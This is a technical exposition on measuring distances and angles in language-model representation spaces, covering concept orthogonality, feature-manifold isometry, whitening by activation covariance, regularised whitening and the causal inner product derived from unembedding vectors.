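This equation involves only logits and holds in any coordinates. It relates an activation difference to an unembedding difference, so it doesn't by itself show that two concepts are orthogonal in the same space. To show that, Jiang and colleagues need matched representations, meaning that a concept's activation difference points in the same direction as its unembedding difference. If language is matched, its unembedding difference is orthogonal to the one for gender under the Euclidean inner product.

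Whether activations match unembedding differences depends on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies activations by A⁻ᵀ but unembedding differences by A. The argument for the Euclidean product therefore depends on whether training produces representations in which the two match.

Jiang and colleagues prove that it does in a simplified problem. When a context fixes a concept, tokens with the opposite value should have probability zero. The softmax can't output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. For one concept, let Δ be the unembedding difference between two tokens, and let λ₁ and λ₀ be the activations for contexts that fix the concept to yes and to no. The loss, summed over token pairs, is

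exp(−Δᵀλ₁) + exp(Δᵀλ₀)

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of λ₁ to Δ and subtracts a positive multiple of λ₀. It also moves λ₁ towards Δ and λ₀ away from it. If all these vectors start out orthogonal to each other and equal in length, every Δ for the concept converges to the direction of λ₁ − λ₀. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space approximately meet this condition.

The orthogonality theorem assumes that every combination of concepts has positive probability and appears in training, that each combination has its own token, and that the model has learned the probabilities correctly. The gradient-descent theorem covers only the loss for a single concept. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that in real language models, each combination may not have its own token and the learned probabilities may not be exact.

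In small models trained on simulated data with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between activation differences and unembedding differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.99. Different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they depended on each other in the simulated data, so orthogonality is not evidence that two concepts are independent.

For 27 concepts from the 2023 paper by Park and colleagues, unembedding differences in LLaMA-2 were partly aligned when they represented the same concept and almost orthogonal when they represented different ones. The near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value.

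The tests of matching are more informative. For pairs of French and Spanish sentences in LLaMA-2, the average activation difference aligned more closely with related token concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. The model shows some of the predicted matching, but not enough to establish that the Euclidean product is the correct inner product.

### From cosine similarity to path distance

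Orthogonality concerns directions for separate concepts, whereas for a feature manifold the question is whether distances between activations correspond to distances between the feature's values. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance δ between any two. If the feature is the year, the set might be the numbers 1900 to 1999, with the number of years between them as the distance. If the feature is the day of the year, the set is a circle, on which 31 December is one day from 1 January.

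The first of their two hypotheses is that each value z corresponds to exactly one unit vector φ(z), and that φ is continuous. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the manifold has the same topology as the feature. For example, a circle of dates becomes a closed loop. The hypothesis does not determine the manifold's lengths or angles.

The second hypothesis is that, for values close enough together, cosine similarity depends only on squared feature distance:

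cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(δ(z, z′)²)

Here g is a twice continuously differentiable function with g′(0) < 0, so the cosine falls as nearby values move apart. The same g must apply everywhere, so two dates one day apart must have the same cosine in January as in July.

The theorem follows from the relation between chords and cosines. For unit vectors, g(0) = 1, and the squared chord is

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(δ²) = −2g′(0)δ² + terms of order δ⁴

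For a small step, the chord is therefore approximately √(−2g′(0)) δ. Now divide a path of length L in feature space into n equal steps. The error in each step is at most a constant times (L/n)², so the total error is at most a constant times L²/n, which vanishes as n grows. The exact result is

path length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × path length in feature space

The factor is the same for every path and only sets the unit of measurement, so the shortest paths on the manifold correspond to the shortest paths in feature space. This correspondence is an isometry up to scale.

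Chord distances need not behave this way. For g(s) = exp(−s/2), the factor is 1, and along an interval the distances are:

| Feature distance | Cosine | Chord distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 3 |

The chord distance levels off at about 1.41 as the cosine approaches zero, while the path distance keeps growing. Modell and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from this bending, because a curve that passes through more dimensions lets later linear steps compute more functions of the feature.

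### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested their theory on three features. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. For calendar years, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They kept the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder associated with years and scaled it to unit length.

They estimated path distance by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the resulting network. They then compared these distances with the proposed feature distances.

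| Feature | Proposed distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Angle on the colour wheel | Isometry only weakly plausible |
| Years | Number of years apart | Correct order, but no isometry |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation 0.99 |
| Dates | Days apart around the year | Correlation 0.97 |

The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position. The calendar scale fails because recent years are further apart. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year.

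The logarithmic scale came after the calendar scale had failed. For any open curve of finite length, some relabelling of the values makes feature distance equal to path distance, so it is not surprising that some scale fits. It is more interesting that such a simple formula fits so well. The evidence would be stronger if the same formula, with each model's release year, also fitted other models.

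Cosine similarity did not follow the proposed distance for dates that were far apart. This is consistent with the theory, whose second hypothesis applies only to nearby values.

The results also depend on how the researchers prepared the data. The text embeddings fitted a simple feature distance only after projection onto the first few principal components. The discarded components often showed clear structure, so the projection removed more than noise. It also used the Euclidean inner product to choose which directions to keep. The neighbour network can also contain false shortcuts between distant parts of a curve, and Modell and colleagues report that they often had to remove these links by hand.

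Only the years test uses activations from a language model. Users normally compare text embeddings by cosine similarity, so good results for colours and dates do not show that it works equally well for activations. In the years test, the sparse autoencoder had already removed most of the activation, possibly including the rogue dimensions that make raw cosines unreliable in GPT-2.

The theorem does not single out the Euclidean product either. It is stated for that product, but the same proof works for any inner product Q, as long as Q is used to scale vectors to unit length, compute cosines and measure paths. The second hypothesis has to be tested separately for each Q, and Modell and colleagues tested it only for the Euclidean product. Another inner product would generally stretch some parts of the curve of years more than others, so log(2019 − year) might no longer fit.

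## Whitening by the activation covariance

Standardisation, the remedy that worked best against rogue dimensions, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. Whitening does the same for every direction in activation space, including directions that mix many coordinates. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect N activations from one layer and subtract their mean μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the N activations.
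3. Set Q = Σ⁻¹.

The squared distance between two activations is then (h − h′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − h′), the square of the Mahalanobis distance. As with the Euclidean product, centring the activations themselves affects cosines but not distances. Step 3 requires Σ to be invertible, which takes at least d + 1 activations.

### Different whitening maps, identical distances

A whitening map is a matrix W that gives the activations the identity covariance. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that W must satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Every solution has the form W = RΣ^(−1/2), where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric square root of Σ⁻¹ and R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. R changes no lengths or angles, so all whitening maps give the same distances. Three maps appear most often:

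- ZCA whitening uses Σ^(−1/2) itself.
- PCA whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation.
- Cholesky whitening uses a triangular matrix.

If Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the activations have a standard deviation of 3 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

| Map | The step (3, 3) becomes | The step (1, −1) becomes | Lengths |
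|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | 4.24 and 1.41 |
| ZCA | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| PCA | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Cholesky | (0.45, 1.34) | (1.34, −0.45) | 1.41 and 1.41 |

The first step is three times as long as the second before whitening, but every whitening map makes them equally long. The maps differ only in the individual coordinates they produce. Kessy and colleagues show that ZCA keeps the whitened coordinates as close as possible to the original ones, while PCA whitening puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates.

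The choice of whitening map matters only if the analysis uses individual coordinates, for example by discarding some. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) includes a variant that keeps only the k leading principal components before whitening. Two activations that differ only in the discarded components then have distance zero.

After whitening, the whole set of activations has variance 1 in every direction, so PCA on that set has no leading component. PCA on a subset, such as the average activations for the months, can still reveal structure.

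### Distances in standard deviations

A linear readout assigns each activation h the number wᵀh, for some fixed vector w. Over the chosen data, this number has standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). The readout therefore separates two activations with difference u by |wᵀu| / √(wᵀΣw) standard deviations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value that any w can achieve is

max over w of |wᵀu| / √(wᵀΣw) = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

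and w = Σ⁻¹u achieves it. The whitened distance is thus the greatest number of standard deviations by which any linear readout can separate the two activations.

In the two-dimensional example, two points that differ by u = (1, 0) are 0.45 standard deviations apart on the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Their whitened distance is larger, 0.75, because the best readout, proportional to (5, −4), uses the second coordinate to cancel variation that the two coordinates share.

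The average squared whitened distance between two independent activations is 2d, and each principal direction contributes exactly 2. In the earlier example of a massive activation, one coordinate out of 1,536 accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance, and hence of the average squared Euclidean distance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening reduces its share to 0.07 per cent.

Whitening gives more weight to directions in which activations hardly vary and less to the dominant ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examined this effect in language models with one, two and four layers, using held-out activations from just before the final normalisation. The raw variances were very uneven across coordinates, and whitening made them much more even. This helped the paper's method, which searches for rare outputs by taking random steps of the same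 typical size in every direction. Equal weighting suits that search, but it is an assumption that needs to be justified when studying the shape of a feature manifold.

### Choosing the covariance

A whitened distance depends on the data used to compute Σ, and the choice of data usually matters more than any other step. The usual causal inner product applies the same construction to unembedding vectors instead of activations. For activations, there are three main options for this data.

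When the covariance is estimated from all activations on a broad corpus, the whitened distance measures a difference between activations relative to their variation across general text. A difference along a direction in which activations vary widely adds little to the distance, even if the feature under study uses that direction.

One option is to whiten by the spread within each feature value. For months, the researcher subtracts the January mean from many January activations, does the same for every other month, and pools the results into one covariance matrix, Σ_W. This matrix captures the variation that remains when the month is fixed, such as variation from the topic of the sentence or the position of the word. The whitened distance between two month means then measures how well a linear readout can tell the months apart despite that variation.

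Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the same distance. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, write Fisher's LDA rule as a comparison between whitened means. The rule has the lowest possible error rate if the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. For two equally common classes whose means are a whitened distance Δ apart, that error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

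Pooling assumes that the spread is similar at every value. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) points out that whitening all the data by one class's covariance distorts the geometry of the other class. Estimating Σ_W also takes a lot of data. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimate is singular, and Chen and Tang cite an earlier proof that LDA with a pseudo-inverse can then do no better than guessing. Their remedy assumes that only a few directions have large variance. They estimate those directions separately and give the others a single average variance, so the metric is Euclidean within those other directions.

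**The feature's own mean points.** This option computes Σ from only the twelve month averages. It is convenient because the averages are already available, but whitening with this Σ removes the information the researcher wants to study.

The reason is already visible with two values. The total covariance of a data set is the covariance within values plus the covariance between their means. For two equally common values whose means differ by δ, it is Σ_W + δδᵀ/4. If Δ is the distance between the means under Σ_W⁻¹, the squared distance under the inverse of the total covariance is

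Δ² / (1 + Δ²/4)

| Distance using the within-value spread, Δ | Error rate of the best classifier | Distance using the total covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.79 |
| 10 | below 0.0001% | 1.96 |

The distance under the total covariance never exceeds 2, however well the model separates the two values, because greater separation also increases the covariance used to measure that distance.

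The same limit applies to any number of values. Suppose each of two values makes up a fraction p of the data. For any readout w, the two groups alone contribute at least p(wᵀδ)²/2 to the variance wᵀΣw. The readout formula then gives

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ 2/p

In a broad corpus where each month accounts for one token in 10,000, the limit on the squared distance is 20,000 and rarely has much effect. In a data set made up only of months, p is 1/12 and the limit is 24.

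### Twelve month means become a simplex

When the data consist only of the n mean points, every pair reaches this limit if the points are affinely independent, meaning that no point lies in the flat space spanned by the others. This is usually true, and almost certainly true of the averages for the twelve months.

Place the centred means side by side as the columns of a matrix X with d rows and n columns. Then Σ = XXᵀ/n. This matrix has rank n − 1, so we use its pseudo-inverse Σ⁺, which acts as the inverse within the span of the centred points. The inner products of the whitened points form the matrix

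XᵀΣ⁺X = n Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X = nP

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of X. Centring makes every row of X sum to zero, and the rank is n − 1, so the row space contains all vectors of length n whose entries sum to zero. The projection onto that space is P = I − J/n, where J is the matrix with every entry equal to 1. Therefore

XᵀΣ⁺X = nI − J

Each whitened point has squared length n − 1, and any two have inner product −1, so the squared distance between any two is (n − 1) + (n − 1) + 2 = 2n.

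The result does not depend on the points' original positions. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (10, 1) have Euclidean distances of 1, 9.06 and 10.05. Their inverse covariance matrix has rows (6, −57) and (−57, 546). With this matrix as the metric, all three squared distances equal 6.

After whitening, the twelve month means are all √24 ≈ 4.90 apart. They form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, so January is as far from February as from July. Twelve months can be arranged in a ring in almost 20 million ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, and the whitened distances fit all of them equally well. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing Σ changes the squared distance to 2(n − 1), but the points are still equidistant.

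If the twelve means lay exactly in a plane, they would not be affinely independent, and whitening would preserve their order around the ring. In practice they also scatter a little in nine other directions, partly because of noise in the averages, and whitening gives each of those directions the same weight as the two directions of the ring. Keeping only the two leading principal components before whitening avoids the problem, but it selects those components by Euclidean variance.

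The result also holds for points that are not averages. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, any 4,097 affinely independent activations become equidistant when whitened by their own covariance.

### Whitening and generalisation

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, study how the same algebra affects neural network training. They collect the inner products between all training examples in the matrix K = XᵀX. Their first theorem shows that a network trained by gradient descent learns about the inputs only through K and the labels, provided its first layer is fully connected and that layer's initial weights favour no direction.

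They then show that whitening turns K into the identity matrix if there are no more examples than dimensions. They omit centring and the factor 1/n, so their whitened points are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, but the points are again all equidistant. If training and test examples are whitened together, the network's predictions on the test examples carry no information about the correct labels. If the whitening uses only the training examples, the network can still interpolate between them, and the theory predicts that it will generalise poorly rather than not at all.

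Whitening removes only part of the information when there are more examples than dimensions. For 200 examples in 100 dimensions, 15,050 numbers are enough to describe what the network can use from the original data, and 10,000 are enough after whitening. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to do little harm when examples greatly outnumber dimensions.

They also explain the effect in linear models, where gradient descent learns directions with large variance first. If the signal lies in those directions and the noise lies elsewhere, stopping training early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening makes the model learn the signal and the noise at the same speed. An interpretability researcher who computes distances from whitened activations faces the same loss of information, because those distances depend on the activations only through K.

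### Regularised whitening

A common compromise adds a constant to the variance in every direction before inverting:

Q = (Σ + αI)⁻¹, with α > 0

A principal direction with variance σ² receives the weight 1/(σ² + α). Directions with variance well above α are whitened almost completely, while those with variance well below α all receive nearly the same weight, as they would under the Euclidean product. The distances approach the whitened ones as α approaches zero, and Q approaches I/α, a scaled Euclidean product, as α grows.

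Suppose the month means lie on an evenly spaced ring with variance 10 in each of its two directions, and also have variance 0.1 in each of nine other directions.

| α | Ring's share of the average squared distance | January–July distance divided by January–February distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 92% | 2.9 |
| Very large (Euclidean) | 96% | 3.3 |

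The ratio in the last column would be 3.9 for a perfectly flat ring. The order of the months reappears for any α above zero, but the ring dominates only when α is well above the variance of the other directions.

In practice the constant is often added to make Σ invertible. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates a separate covariance for each layer of a language model from 600 prompts, half harmful and half ordinary, and sets α to 0.001 before computing whitened cosines. A covariance from 600 activations has rank at most 599, far below the dimension of most current language models. Every direction with zero estimated variance gets a weight of 1/α = 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with variance 1. The part of a vector that lies in these zero-variance directions can therefore dominate the cosine, and its influence depends directly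 on α.

Regularisation also changes how the metric behaves under reparameterisation. The inverse covariance follows the rule Q → AQAᵀ for every invertible A, but the added αI follows it only when A is a rotation or reflection. Regularised distances therefore rely, like Euclidean ones, on the assumption that the coordinates training produced are meaningful up to rotation.

### What α means for a linear decoder

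Regularised whitening has an exact interpretation in terms of ridge regression, which fits a linear decoder while penalising large weights. Take N centred activations h_j and give each a numerical label t_j, with the labels also averaging zero. For example, the label might be positive for French text and negative for English. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

average of (wᵀh_j − t_j)² + α‖w‖²

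Setting the gradient to zero gives (Σ + αI)w = (1/N) Σ_j t_j h_j, where Σ_j denotes a sum over the activations. The decoder's prediction for an activation h is then

hᵀw = (1/N) Σ_j (hᵀQh_j) t_j

The inner product of h and h_j under Q, divided by N, is the weight of h_j's label in the prediction for h. When two activations have a large inner product, the label of one contributes strongly to the decoder's prediction for the other. This holds for every set of labels, so the inner product summarises all linear decoding tasks.

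If α = 0 and the points are affinely independent, whitening maps them to a simplex whose matrix of inner products is NI − J, so the prediction for each point is its own label. A decoder can then fit any labelling of the twelve months perfectly, but January's label gives no specific information about February's. When α is very large, each label's weight is proportional to a Euclidean inner product.

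Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), two measures for comparing networks, both quantify how well the networks' optimal linear decoders agree, on average over many tasks. CKA in its linear form uses Euclidean inner products, while CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps.

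This interpretation suggests choosing the α at which decoders best predict held-out labels. The resulting distances would describe what an external decoder can learn from the activations, which may differ from what the model's later layers use.

### Results from trained encoders

Whitening can reveal when a good fit depends on a few dominant directions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tests whether an image's embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, such as a shape vector plus a colour vector. It measures the fit by R², the fraction of variance that the sum explains. Raw R² weights each principal direction by its variance, while whitened R² weights them all equally.

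Examples with invented two-dimensional data show how whitening changes R². In one, noise disrupts the additive structure, but a dominant direction keeps the raw R² at 0.813. Whitening lowers it to 0.509. In another, the embeddings contain no information about the second concept, yet the raw R² is 0.991. Whitening lowers it to 0.564, close to the 0.5 that results from a perfect fit in one direction and none in the other. When the fit is perfect, whitening does not change the score.

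Uselis and colleagues studied image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They kept only the directions that linear probes use for the concepts, then whitened the result. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Encoders with higher R² also recognised unseen combinations of concepts more accurately, which is evidence that R² after whitening measures something useful.

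In other cases whitening makes little difference. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho, 2026) used four existing data sets in which people listed words or properties. A text-embedding model turned each growing list into a path. The study measured the size of each step, changes in speed and direction, and the distance from the centre of the path.

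In a preliminary check with an OpenAI embedding model, ZCA whitening left these measures nearly unchanged in the two data sets with about 20 items per list. In the two with about five items per list, the measures changed slightly, in no consistent direction. The measures summarize whole paths, so they can stay stable while individual distances change. The check also used text embeddings, so it is weak evidence about the activations of a language model with massive activations or rogue dimensions.

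Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, examined which directions a whitened length depends on. They whitened embeddings of 5,000 photographs from six image encoders and embeddings of the matching captions. In the five cases they analysed in detail, the leading directions carried 66 to 69 per cent of the average squared length before whitening and 9 to 27 per cent afterwards. Whitening gives every direction equal variance, so the k leading directions out of d always carry k/d of the average squared length afterwards. For one CLIP model, the leading 95 of 768 directions therefore carry 12 per cent.

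The remaining directions contained some signal. An image's whitened length, which is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with its distance from its 20 nearest neighbours, so atypical images tended to have large whitened lengths. Ahnouch and Elaachak also used the squared length to distinguish the photographs from images in other collections. With one CLIP model, an image from another collection had a larger squared length than one of the photographs 89.5 per cent of the time. Using only the low-variance directions gave 89.6 per cent, and using only the leading ones gave 41.4 per cent, which is worse than chance.

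Researchers often treat whitened embeddings as normally distributed, which would let them convert a length into a probability. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that a threshold that should flag 1 per cent of images under this assumption flagged 31 per cent. They also point out that the average squared whitened length equals d for any data set whitened by its own covariance, so finding that value is not evidence that the embeddings are normally distributed.

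The results depended on the image collection used for whitening, and the effect was strongest for narrow collections. For photographs of house numbers, one CLIP model's embeddings had an effective rank of 9 out of 512, so 98 per cent of the average squared whitened length came from outside the leading directions. Activations that differ only in the month mentioned also form a narrow collection, and whitening by their covariance would shift weight away from the ring in the same way.

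## The causal inner product: how it is built from the unembedding

Whitened distances depend on which texts a researcher feeds to the model. The causal inner product instead takes its covariance from the unembedding vectors, which are fixed weights, so anyone with the model can compute the same matrix without choosing a corpus. Park and colleagues started by requiring two concepts that can vary independently in the output to be orthogonal, and then worked out which inner products have that property.

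### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify a binary concept like male → female by its counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The order of the words in each pair fixes the sign of the concept.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has a word. Male → female and English → French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English → French and English → Russian are not separable, because no word is both the French and the Russian version.

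The idea comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which studies text-to-image models. In that paper, two concepts are separable if an image can be assembled from one part that depends only on the first concept, another that depends only on the second, and a remainder that depends on neither. Species and sex are not separable, because no part of the image shows sex independently of species. For example, antlers indicate a male deer but not a male human.

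Defining concepts by word pairs limits which concepts the theory covers. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no pair of single tokens expresses truthfulness. A pair can also express several concepts at once. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Other pairs can't be used because of the tokeniser. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own.

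### Reading a concept and steering it

A concept has an unembedding representation γ̄_W if the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ̄_W for every counterfactual pair (Y(0), Y(1)). In a real model this holds only approximately. For the pair "king" and "queen", the log-odds are then

log [P(queen | λ) / P(king | λ)] = λᵀ(γ_queen − γ_king) = α λᵀγ̄_W

where the positive number α may differ from pair to pair. The vector γ̄_W therefore reads the concept from an activation, as a linear probe does. A trained probe can also pick up correlated concepts. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect gender, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

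Activations have a direction for the concept too. Consider the contexts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second makes female words more probable but should leave the odds of every separable concept unchanged once gender is given. If all such pairs of contexts differ in the same direction, that direction is the embedding representation λ̄_W. Written in terms of logits, the conditions are

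λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W

These conditions determine λ̄_W up to its length if the unembedding directions of W and of d − 1 concepts separable from it form a basis of the space. λ̄_W is a steering direction because adding cλ̄_W to an activation, with c > 0, raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

The reading direction and the steering direction need not be parallel. In the earlier four-token model, after the change of coordinates, the unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "king", (2, 2) for "queen", (2, 3) for "roi" and (3, 3) for "reine". The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). A steering direction for gender must have a dot product of zero with (1, 1), so it is (1, −1).

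| Vector added to the activation | Change in logits: king, queen, roi, reine | Log-odds of female over male | Log-odds of French over English |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the reading direction | +1, +2, +2, +3 | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1), the steering direction | −1, 0, −1, 0 | +1 | 0 |

Adding the reading direction to an activation is common, but it changes the language as well as the gender. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues call the practice a type mismatch, because a probe is a linear function on activations, not an activation.

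### The unification theorem

A causal inner product on unembedding differences is a symmetric positive definite matrix M with

γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z

Park and colleagues proved that multiplying by any such M turns a concept's reading direction into its steering direction:

M γ̄_W = λ̄_W, up to a positive factor

To prove this, we only need to check that Mγ̄_W meets the two conditions on λ̄_W. The product of Mγ̄_W with γ̄_W is γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W, which is positive because M is positive definite. Its product with γ̄_Z is zero by the definition of a causal inner product. Under the basis assumption above, only one direction meets both conditions.

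In the toy model, the unembedding covariance has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). With this inverse as M, the inner product of the gender direction (1, 0) and the language direction (1, 1) is 4 − 4 = 0, although the Euclidean angle between them is 45°. Multiplying (1, 0) by M gives (4, −4), which is 4 times the steering direction in the table.

The theorem links differences between word vectors, probes and steering vectors, all of which researchers call linear representations. Lee and colleagues treat work on this causal version as a separate line of research within the linear representation hypothesis. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) presents the result as a shared space with coordinates g = A(γ − γ₀) for tokens and ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ for contexts, where γ₀ is a constant vector. Mapping with A = M^(1/2)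 makes each concept's reading and steering directions coincide, which an arbitrary invertible A does not guarantee.

### Finding M from the vocabulary

In principle, a researcher could find M by measuring many concept directions and solving for a matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. In LLaMA-2 7B, where d is 4,096, this would take thousands of concepts, and Park and colleagues had 27. They therefore assumed that, for separable concepts W and Z, λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are independent, where γ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The proof needs only that they are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that a random vocabulary word is French should help little in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman.

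Suppose there are d concepts, every two of them separable, whose unembedding directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under M and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix G. The form of M then follows in three steps:

1. The columns are orthonormal under M, so GᵀMG = I. This gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. By the unification theorem, the columns of MG are the steering directions. Their products with a random γ are uncorrelated, so (MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG) is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Call it D⁻¹.
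3. Step 1 gives MG = G⁻ᵀ. Substituting this into step 2 and inverting both sides gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

The diagonal matrix D contains the d free numbers that, as noted earlier, Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing. They remain because a symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries and orthogonality imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions. In their experiments Park and colleagues set D = I, so that Cov(γ) = GGᵀ and

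M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

This choice has a practical advantage. The general solution is

M⁻¹ = Cov(γ)^(1/2) R D Rᵀ Cov(γ)^(1/2)

where R is an orthogonal matrix that depends on the concept directions. R cancels only if D is a multiple of the identity. Up to overall scale, D = I is therefore the only choice that lets a researcher compute M without knowing any concepts. With this M, the covariance of λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ equals γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z, so two concepts are orthogonal exactly when they are uncorrelated over the vocabulary.

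For every positive definite M, some G and D satisfy both equations, so the equations restrict the choice of inner product only when the columns of G have to be the directions of actual concepts. The Euclidean product, M = I, then satisfies them only if the concept directions are orthogonal and lie along the principal axes of the unembedding vectors.

The assumption of a full basis is also strong. For LLaMA-2 7B, it requires 4,096 concepts, any two of which can vary independently, and nobody has a list of such concepts. Pairwise independence is still less demanding than requiring a token for every combination of the concepts. The model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is too small for that with even 15 binary concepts.

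*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies the map M^(1/2) to an unembedding matrix before training sparse autoencoders on it, and reports that the features were not meaningful without this step.

### What D determines

The choice of D determines how long each concept's direction is relative to the others, and therefore the angles between directions that combine several concepts. It does not affect the steering directions of the d concepts, because the conditions that define them do not involve M.

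In the original coordinates of the toy model, gender is (1, 0) and language is (0, 1). Every diagonal M with positive entries m₁ and m₂ keeps them orthogonal, so each such M defines a causal inner product. But the angle between the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "king" to "reine" depends on M. It is 45° if m₁ = m₂ and 72° if m₂ is nine times m₁.

This freedom matters for feature manifolds such as the months of the year. A month can't be both February and July, so the concepts January → February and January → July are not causally separable. The orthogonality requirement therefore doesn't directly fix any angle among the twelve months. The formula M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives them angles and distances, but these depend on the choice D = I as well as on the causal argument.

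Setting D = I measures each concept in units of its standard deviation over the vocabulary. Suppose 200 of 32,000 tokens form male–female pairs, with coordinates −½ and ½ along the gender direction, and every other token has coordinate 0. The standard deviation is 0.04, so the step from "king" to "queen" is about 25 standard deviations long. If 20,000 tokens form English–French pairs in the same way, the step from "king" to "roi" is only about 2.5 standard deviations long. The gender step is ten times as long because fewer tokens express gender.

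### The matching matrix for activations

M measures differences between unembedding vectors. The correct matrix for activations is its inverse. It is easy to use M for activations by mistake, because both kinds of vector have d entries and the calculation runs without an error.

To see why, use the shared space. An activation λ becomes ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ with A = M^(1/2), and distances there are Euclidean. The squared distance between two activations is therefore

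‖A⁻ᵀ(λ − λ′)‖² = (λ − λ′)ᵀM⁻¹(λ − λ′)

So Q = M⁻¹, and with the usual choice of M,

Q = Cov(γ)

The earlier reparameterisation test leads to the same conclusion. Cov(γ) passes the test as a matrix on activations, but Cov(γ)⁻¹ does not, so distances between activations under Cov(γ)⁻¹ would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The distance under Cov(γ) has a direct meaning. Moving from λ′ to λ changes the logit of token y by (λ − λ′)ᵀγ_y. For a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the variance of this change is

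Var[(λ − λ′)ᵀγ] = (λ − λ′)ᵀ Cov(γ) (λ − λ′)

The squared distance between two activations is thus the variance, over the vocabulary, of the change in logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither this variance nor the probabilities. The squared distance also equals half the average squared change in the log-odds between two randomly drawn tokens.

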